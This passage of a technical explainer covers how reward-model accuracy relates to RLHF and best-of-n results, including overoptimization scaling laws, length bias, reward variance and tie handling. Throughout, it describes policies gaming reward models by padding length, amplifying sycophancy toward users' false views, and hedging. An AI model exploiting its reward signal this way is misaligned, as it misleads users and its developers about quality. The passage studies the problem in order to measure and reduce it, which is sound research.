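Comparing more pairs doesn't help if the reward model is biased toward the worse policy. Suppose A's summary is better in 55 percent of pairs, but B writes longer summaries and the reward model favors length. It is right 70 percent of the time when B's summary is better and only 60 percent when A's is. Its overall accuracy is still about 65 percent, but it picks A's summary in only 46.5 percent of pairs. It therefore ranks the worse policy higher, and a larger sample would make the developers more confident in that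 wrong answer.

### When the assumptions fail

The best-of-n calculation assumes that the distributions are normal, that the errors are unrelated to what the policy can exploit, and that the policy's samples stay the same. All three assumptions can fail with real reward models.

The shape of the error distribution matters most when n is large, because best-of-n then depends almost entirely on the few highest scores. With 64 samples, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution about half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens as n grows when quality has a fixed maximum and each score is quality plus an error.

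If the errors are normal, the chosen answer keeps getting better and approaches the maximum. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, improvement levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, a very high score is eventually almost unrelated to quality, so the gain rises at first and then disappears.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can even do worse than choosing at random if the errors are largest for bad answers, because the highest scores then tend to go to bad answers that were overrated by chance. In one simulation, best-of-n got worse as n grew even though the scores put 82.8 percent of pairs in the right order, so an accuracy well above 65 percent doesn't rule out this problem. But Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare when they used real reward models to choose among up to 32 answers, and all the failures were in programming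 tasks.

Without the normality assumption, pairwise accuracy also can't guarantee a gain in average quality, because it counts a disastrous mistake the same as a trivial one. A policy could win most comparisons and still have lower average quality because of a few terrible outputs. For win rate, however, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result when the reward model misorders few pairs of the policy's own samples.

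If selection or training can exploit patterns in the reward model's errors, a higher score may stop meaning better quality. This happened in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), where accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent as n rose to 512.

The assumption that samples stay the same holds for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, which gradually replaces the samples on which developers measured the reward model's accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's larger reward model fell from 69.7 percent on the supervised model's samples to 62.3 percent on the trained policy's. Before any correction for label noise, these accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.58 and 0.38. A forecast based on the higher correlation would overestimate the gains from further training, so developers need to measure accuracy again on the new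 policy's samples.

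## How optimization magnifies the reward model's errors

A reward model that misjudges many summaries can still improve a policy if its mistakes don't favor one kind of summary. If they favor longer summaries, for example, the policy learns to write longer summaries, and more training makes the problem worse. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

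Suppose a reward model's score equals a summary's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model adds a bonus of 0.05 for an unnecessary detail. If two summaries are equally good and only one has the detail, that one scores higher about 53 percent of the time, so the bonus is hard to notice in a single pair. Over 10,000 such pairs, the random errors nearly cancel, and the average difference has a standard error of about 0.007, one-seventh of the bonus. Reinforcement learning adds up many small differences like these, so the policy learns to include the detail.

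A reward model gives the same summary of the same post the same score every time, so the errors are random only from one summary to another. They average out because the policy keeps writing different summaries of different posts, and whatever made one summary overrated doesn't raise the next one's score.

Best-of-n favors summaries whose random errors raised their scores, so those errors do not average out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat this as one form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Random errors of this kind therefore make optimization less efficient but never make the policy worse. If quality falls as the score rises, either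 the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution or some of them are systematic.

A systematic error can also look like accuracy in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model that learns to reward length will predict people's choices fairly well. But a policy trained on its scores can add words without adding information, and length then stops tracking quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small worked example in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward had predicted acceptability in the training data.

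### Why a small bonus can decide a close pair

Suppose a reward model judges quality perfectly but adds 0.2 to the score of the longer summary in each pair, and the longer summary is equally likely to be better or worse. The bonus changes the order only when the shorter summary is better by less than 0.2, which happens more often when the summaries are close in quality.

| Typical quality gap (standard deviation) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the longer summary is better | Accuracy when the shorter summary is better | Longer summary scores higher |
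|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92% | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 100% | 69% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 100% | 42% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 100% | 5% | 98% |

The reward model is the same in every row. When the summaries differ a lot in quality, the length bonus rarely matters. When they are nearly equal, the reward model almost always picks the longer one, and its accuracy is close to 50 percent.

A reward model with random errors could also score 71 percent on such pairs. It would favor longer and shorter summaries equally often, so training wouldn't push the policy toward either length. With the bonus, the policy would learn to write longer summaries. Accuracy alone can't show whether training on close pairs is safe. It helps to check the direction of the errors, for example by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where people chose the longer summary and pairs where they chose the shorter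 one.

### The evidence on length

In the test of edited summaries, the larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained preferred edits that lengthened a summary about as often as people did, but it preferred edits that shortened one about 10 percentage points less often than people did.

People also liked the longer edits more, perhaps because adding a missing fact improves a summary more than cutting a few words. But the difference between longer and shorter edits was 12 points for people and 23 points for the reward model. It was also 23 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so the larger model was no less sensitive to length, although it was more accurate overall.

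Most of this bias doesn't show in the overall figures, which imply that about three-quarters of the edits lengthened the summary. The large reward model's average was less than 2 points below people's, but it would have been about 5 points below if half the edits had shortened the summary.

Ordinary pairs of samples are weaker evidence of a bias toward longer summaries. On samples from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model picked the longer summary 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for labelers. This difference doesn't prove a bias, because if 55 percent of people preferred the longer summary in every pair, a reward model that always predicted the majority would pick the longer one every time. The edit test avoids this problem. A model that predicted the majority should have preferred the shorter edits more often than individual labelers did, but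 the reward model preferred them less often.

Length is also far from the main source of error on these samples. The reward model's ranking differed from the labeler's on about 30 percent of pairs, and the published rates imply that the model scored the longer summary higher in about 56 percent of those cases. If length explained most of the disagreements, that share would be much higher.

Even a slight bias toward longer summaries in the reward model can matter after a million rounds of training. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the final policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size, though some of that reflected labelers' real preference for longer summaries. The 48-token limit kept the summaries from getting even longer. In experiments without such a tight limit, Gao and colleagues saw trained policies give very long answers where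 people would have preferred short ones.

Other systematic errors can come from the people who label the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the case where raters tend to favor answers that affirm a user's stated view, even a false one. The reward is then higher for answers that agree with the user, and optimization amplifies this bias. A reward model with this fault could predict the raters' choices very accurately, so testing it against those choices would not reveal the fault.

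### Training harder against an earlier reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the summaries got worse. They used an earlier version of the reward model, trained on roughly three-quarters as many comparisons as the final one. They trained policies against it using PPO with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

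Light optimization against the reward model produced summaries that people liked more. As optimization grew stronger, people's preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated. Policies with higher scores wrote summaries people liked less, so choosing among these policies by score would have led to a bad choice.

One of the overoptimized policies reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. The researchers described its output as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but said the summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. The reward model's training data contained little text of this kind. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and those policies had been trained against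 a still earlier reward model.

Overoptimization also occurs with metrics that are not learned, such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap. When the researchers used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Measuring such curves with human labels is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

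The labels always favored the answer that the gold model scored higher, so they contained no disagreement, yet the gold score still rose and then fell. Disagreement among people can make a reward model worse, but overoptimization happens without it.

The curves followed simple formulas when the researchers measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

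reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The second formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million.

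Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction with a run up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so policies could be optimized further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size. Gao and colleagues think random error mostly lowers α, while β mostly reflects errors on outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. This is their interpretation of the curves, as the study did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

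Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance. It only made training stop earlier, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests why fresh data helps. If developers divide training into k stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the final gain increases by βd log k. The new reward models reduce the loss that β describes, but not the loss from random error.

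### What later work has changed

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in newer systems, but the exact formulas remain somewhat uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is right.

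The same study found that policies with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. When a policy can no longer raise its reward through one simple feature, it may exploit others.

Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one. In their theoretical model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, and the reward comes from M comparisons. No policy can then gain more than

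σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit, and with an imperfect reward it risks overoptimization. Extra data raises the limit very slowly: doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, as in going from 100 to 100 million.

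To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent. The two fit almost equally well, and both fit much better than curves based on M or its square root. The predicted curve had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

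They also repeated the test with noisy labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from the gold model's preference. The labels therefore matched that preference about 66 percent of the time, close to the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed on close pairs of summaries. The gains still grew in nearly the same way with more data, although the fit was a little looser. Extra comparisons should gradually average out random labeling errors like these, but not necessarily the errors of labelers who share a bias, which the researchers did not test. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so they did not test the effect on reinforcement learning.

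Current policies can still lose most of their performance to overoptimization. In best-of-n experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks peaked at 17.3 percent, then fell to 1.7 percent with 512 samples. When they ignored the reward model and picked the response that a second network measured as most typical of the policy, accuracy with 512 samples was 22.1 percent. This fits the idea that the reward model's worst errors are on unusual outputs.

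### Distinct pairs or the best outputs?

Researchers disagree about which of a reward model's mistakes do the most damage. Meta's Llama 2 team, whose reward models were far more accurate on clearly different answers than on similar ones, wrote that accuracy on the more distinct answers matters most for improving the chat model. They did not test this directly, but there is good reason to believe it, because choosing a much worse answer usually lowers quality far more than choosing the wrong one of two similar answers.

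In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the best outputs, where a reward model has to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. Their argument rests on a theorem. They rank the starting policy's outputs by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an output at 0.9 is better than 90 percent of the others. The reward model gives each output a score u on the same scale, but it may put the outputs in the wrong order. Training with a KL penalty of strength β (a different quantity from the β in the scaling laws) then multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

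win rate = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of the output with score u. The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different mistakes can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

The exponential gives high-scoring outputs more weight as β falls. At β = 1, outputs in the top tenth by score make up about 15 percent of what the trained policy writes. At β = 0.1, they make up 63 percent and the bottom half makes up less than 1 percent, so mistakes among low-scoring outputs have almost no effect.

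Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates for reward models that reversed the order of either the best or the worst outputs. Mistakes among the best outputs lowered the win rate only slightly at small KL divergences, but it fell sharply as the divergence grew. A reward model that ranked only the top 10 percent of outputs correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergences, even though it reversed the order of the rest.

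The table applies their formula to a perfect ranking and three kinds of mistake. The last column is an extra case where the worst 1 percent of outputs get the highest scores and the rest are ranked correctly.

| | Perfect ranking | Top tenth reversed | All but the top tenth reversed | Worst 1% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 99% | 19% | 98% |
| Win rate at KL 0.04 | 58% | 58% | 47% | 58% |
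| Win rate at KL 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 49% | 77% |
| Win rate at KL 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 64% | 81% |
| Win rate at KL 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 84% | 78% |
| Win rate at KL 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 60% |
| Win rate at KL 3.6 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 37% |

The third column supports the argument. Its reward model gets 81 percent of all pairs wrong, yet strong optimization against it produces an almost perfect policy. At small KL divergences, optimization makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

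But reversing the top tenth does only modest harm. The policy ends up writing outputs from the bottom of that tenth, which still beat 90 percent of what it wrote before. The win rate collapses only if the reward model misplaces a much larger share of the outputs or gives top scores to bad ones. In the last column, every error is on a pair with exactly one output from the worst 1 percent, and most of these pairs differ widely in quality. These are the distinct pairs that the Llama 2 team cared about, but they are so rare that accuracy stays at 98 percent.

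The theorem also assumes that outputs of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover length bias, in which a reward model scores the longer of two equally good summaries higher.

### The rubric experiments

Excellent outputs are hard to get from the policy because it rarely writes them. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn to recognize those models' style. Zhang and colleagues therefore used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model checked which criteria an answer met, and the answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

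To make a rubric better at distinguishing between good answers, the researchers scored a pool of answers from stronger models and asked GPT-4.1 to revise the criteria to separate the top two answers. They could repeat this several times. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also asked for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had mentioned. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

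The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model of the same size. The table shows the results for medical questions and the rubrics' accuracy on 1,000 pairs of answers from the weaker starting model and 1,000 from the stronger one. "Good" and "great" refer to the models whose answers were used for revision.

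| Rubrics | Accuracy, weaker model's answers | Accuracy, stronger model's answers | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

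(Some accuracies are below 50 percent because the researchers counted ties as wrong.)

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits their theory best. The great pair gave higher accuracy on the stronger model's answers, slightly lower accuracy on the weaker model's, and a better policy. The last row fits less well. Its rubrics produced the best policy but were slightly less accurate on the stronger model's answers than the rubrics in the row above. That difference is within the sampling error, but the theory would not have predicted which would work better.

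In longer training runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics or rubrics revised with a single pair peaked early and then quickly got worse. Policies trained on the repeatedly revised, diverse rubrics declined much later. The rubrics ranked in the same order by improvement on general and financial questions as on medical ones.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the correct answers for the accuracy test and judged the final policies. The researchers chose this setup to rule out differences between the source of the reward and the judge, but part of the gain in win rate could come from the policies learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a more independent check that uses criteria written by medical experts.

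The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4.1's choices, using answers from both the policy and a stronger model. The resulting policy won 30.7 percent of comparisons, almost as many as with four great pairs. But its HealthBench score was only 0.303, so some of those wins may have come from style.

### How far the two claims conflict

The Llama 2 team and Zhang and colleagues mostly described different situations. Meta collected new comparisons every week and retrained its reward models as the chat model changed, so it did not optimize against any one reward model for long. *Chasing the Tail* concerns a policy optimized much further against a fixed reward.

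Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that different errors matter as optimization gets stronger. For questions with right and wrong answers, going from one sample to two improves the results whenever right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time, so pairwise accuracy determines whether best-of-n helps at first. With many samples, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores.

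If both sets of scores are normally distributed and right answers score higher on average, the wrong answers eventually take over if their scores vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong answer catches up with the highest right one at around

n = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. This is only a rough guide, but it shows how little accuracy reveals about strong optimization. Take three reward models that all score a right answer above a wrong one 65 percent of the time. If scores vary 10 percent more for wrong answers than for right ones, the crossover comes at about 13 million samples. If they vary 20 percent more, it comes at about 90, and if they vary 50 percent more, at about 3.

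Reinforcement learning depends on the starting policy in a similar way. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze which outputs become more likely during training. An error usually does little harm if the wrongly scored output still scores below the policy's current average, or if the policy hardly ever writes it. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on a mediocre output it already writes often, and scoring that output too low can push the policy toward something better.

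The result about rare outputs is compatible with the idea that errors on unusual outputs cause overoptimization, because the guarantee weakens as training continues. The longer the training, the rarer an output must have been at the start for its score not to matter. An output that was too rare to matter early on can become common later if its score is high enough.

Shang and colleagues also adjusted ranking accuracy to give more weight to harmful mistakes. The adjusted measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Improving much on these measures would be hard without knowing the policy, since the same mistake can be harmless for one policy and serious for another.

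Two outputs can also both be excellent without being close. Both medical answers were excellent, but most doctors would probably prefer the one that recommended imaging. Two poor outputs can be very close, like the flea-treatment summaries that both got the central fact wrong. The Llama 2 team grouped pairs by how much the answers differed, while Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how good the answers were. A reward model could be accurate on distinct pairs and still confuse excellent answers with great ones, or it could tell excellent from great and still be inaccurate on distinct pairs.

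The two descriptions overlap late in training, when most of the policy's samples are both good and similar. Ranking two nearly equal summaries in the wrong order does little harm, and random mistakes of this kind largely cancel. If the reward model consistently scores the longer summary higher, each mistake still does little harm, but every round pushes the policy toward longer summaries until a length limit or the KL penalty stops it.

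## Spread of scores and the treatment of ties

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, and most tests of it leave out pairs in which neither summary is better. But a policy learns slowly if all its summaries get nearly the same score, even when their order is perfect. And if two equally good summaries get different scores, the policy learns a preference unrelated to quality.

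### Why a narrow spread slows training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's own outputs for one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random outputs.

Suppose a policy writes one of three summaries of a post, A, B or C, with equal probability. Their true quality is 1, 0.5 and 0, and two reward models score them as follows.

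| | A | B | C | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scores | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.0003 |
| Wide scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.087 |

Suppose also that each summary has its own logit, the number from which the policy computes its probability. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, change a logit in proportion to the summary's current probability and to how far its score is above average. The average is 0.5 for both reward models. A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 1/3 × 0.02 (about 0.007) with the narrow scores and 1/3 × 0.4 (about 0.133) with the wide scores. The wide scores wrongly rank C above B, but average quality still rises 12.5 times as fast at first as with the narrow scores.

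Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training for language models in general. Researchers already knew that the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, shrinks along with the reward variance. That alone would not make training slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few updates. The new part of the proof rules this out. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy starts on a plateau and needs a long time to leave it. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

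(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much by any measure.

A second theorem covers simplified policies like the one in the example, which have a separate logit for every output. For any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good output and puts nearly everything else in the wrong order. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

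Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate fluent summaries from gibberish by a wide margin and still give a trained policy's summaries almost identical scores. A third theorem shows that the best reward model for one starting policy can train another very slowly. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

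With a KL penalty, narrow scores also change where training ends. If β is 0.05, the ideal policy in the example writes A only 47 percent of the time under the narrow scores, but almost always under the wide ones. Multiplying the narrow scores by 20 would fix both problems, but only because the example uses exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and larger scores also make that estimate noisier. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends that Razin and colleagues found.

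### Training with a perfect but narrow reward

To test the theory, the researchers treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality and used its choices to train five new reward models. The training sets differed in what share of their pairs came from the policy rather than from a public collection of other models' answers. The researchers made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale and used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

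| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The narrowed version of ArmoRM improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the new reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, although the new models ordered at most 66 percent of the policy's outputs correctly. That advantage didn't last, because with longer training against an imperfect reward model, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

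Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation comes from including the narrowed model, which has perfect accuracy by design. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two helped. The best evidence that variance itself matters is that the policy improved slowly when trained with the narrowed scores.

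A wide spread of scores isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise as much.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Earlier experiments had found that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved reward models at many stages of training, and the accuracy of those for relevance ranged from 49 to 69 percent. On all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

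The reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward models on relevance and completeness, but less variable ones on factuality, so variance explains only part of the result. Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 70 to 78 percent were hardly better than the best of those being tested. These models could give a policy a lower score even if it was no worse.

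In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. It predicted PPO results best when the test paired top-ranked answers with middling ones, while pairs of middling and poor answers worked better for best-of-n. This fits the idea that PPO moves the policy further, so errors among the best outputs matter more. Testing on the policy's own answers did not clearly help. The rank correlation with PPO results was 0.61 on the original mix and 0.65 on the policy's own answers, a difference within the error, while the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two gave somewhat better predictions for both methods.

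In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference between the two methods. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and benchmark scores correlated with results at 0.87. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. When well matched to the policy, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even for some of the highest-scoring models.

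This agrees with the best-of-n exception and the theorem about different starting policies. But a mismatched reward model may also be less accurate on the policy's outputs, so low variance may not be the cause. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes raising the variance directly, using an algorithm that adjusts the rewards within each group of outputs before they are used in training.

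### Scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues object that variance in scores helps only when it reflects differences in quality. If a prompt has several equally good answers, any spread among their scores is a false signal. They propose replacing accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. They call a reward model with low specificity oversensitive.

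One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers name a singles or doubles champion. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, but the reward model Skywork V1 gives them scores of −1.7 and −8.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 6.5 means people would choose Strýcová's name more than 99 percent of the time. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scores −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, who didn't win a title there in 2019. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. For ArmoRM, with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale, the figures are 58 and 19 percent.

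Raising the tolerance improves specificity but misses more real differences. To calculate the trade-off, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in whole steps and that each score has an error spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. With ε measured in steps, and for answers one step apart,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At ε = 0.5, the better answer's lead is too small to count if the errors reduce it from one step to less than half a step. This happens one time in eight, so discriminative ability is 87.5 percent. The errors put two equally good answers more than half a step apart a quarter of the time, so specificity is 75 percent.

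| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average is at most 83 percent, whatever tolerance is used. Rounding each score to the nearest quality level brings both measures to 100 percent, because the errors never exceed half a step and every answer therefore gets the score of its own level.

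This perfect result depends on small errors, which reward models don't achieve on close summaries. If a reward model with normally distributed errors is right 65 percent of the time about summaries one step apart, the standard deviation of its errors is nearly two steps. Dividing its scores into two groups at the midpoint between the two levels would then order 37 percent of the unequal pairs correctly and 15 percent wrongly, and would tie the rest. Only about half of the pairs of equally good summaries would be tied.

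### Grouping scores that are too close to call

A developer doesn't know where the quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to separate. They score each output four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the reward model's units (Monte Carlo dropout), and use the variation among the four scores to estimate the model's uncertainty. For every pair of outputs, they calculate the probability that the true scores differ by less than a set amount Δ. They then group the outputs so that every pair in a group exceeds a minimum probability, and replace each output's score with its group's rank.

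For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the minimum probability is 0.8. If each Wimbledon score has an uncertainty of 2 points, the scores for Strýcová and Hsieh have an 89 percent chance of being within 10 points of each other, so the two women can share a group. This removes a false difference between them. But grouping would also put the two men's doubles champions with the two players who won nothing, which removes a real difference.

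The researchers measured this trade-off on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, which consists of 102 handmade prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if it scores every right answer higher than every wrong one. It passes a second test if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread of scores among the right answers. Malik and colleagues included the second test so that training would push a policy more strongly toward right answers than toward a favorite among them.

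These rules still allow considerable oversensitivity. If the reward model scores red 5, green 3 and brown 0, it passes both tests, although its scores imply that 88 percent of people would choose red over green. The specificity figures below use a stricter standard, a tolerance of 10 percent of the normalized spread of scores for the prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped | Benchmark's own score, raw → grouped |
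|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Grouping raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability, slightly for the Skywork models and a lot for GRM. The benchmark score fell in every case, because a prompt fails the accuracy test if even one right answer is grouped with a wrong one. Whether the grouped scores are better therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake harms training.

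In one experiment, the researchers built a false preference into a reward model. Four-fifths of its training pairs compared a response that followed instructions with one that didn't. The rest compared two equally correct responses and always favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

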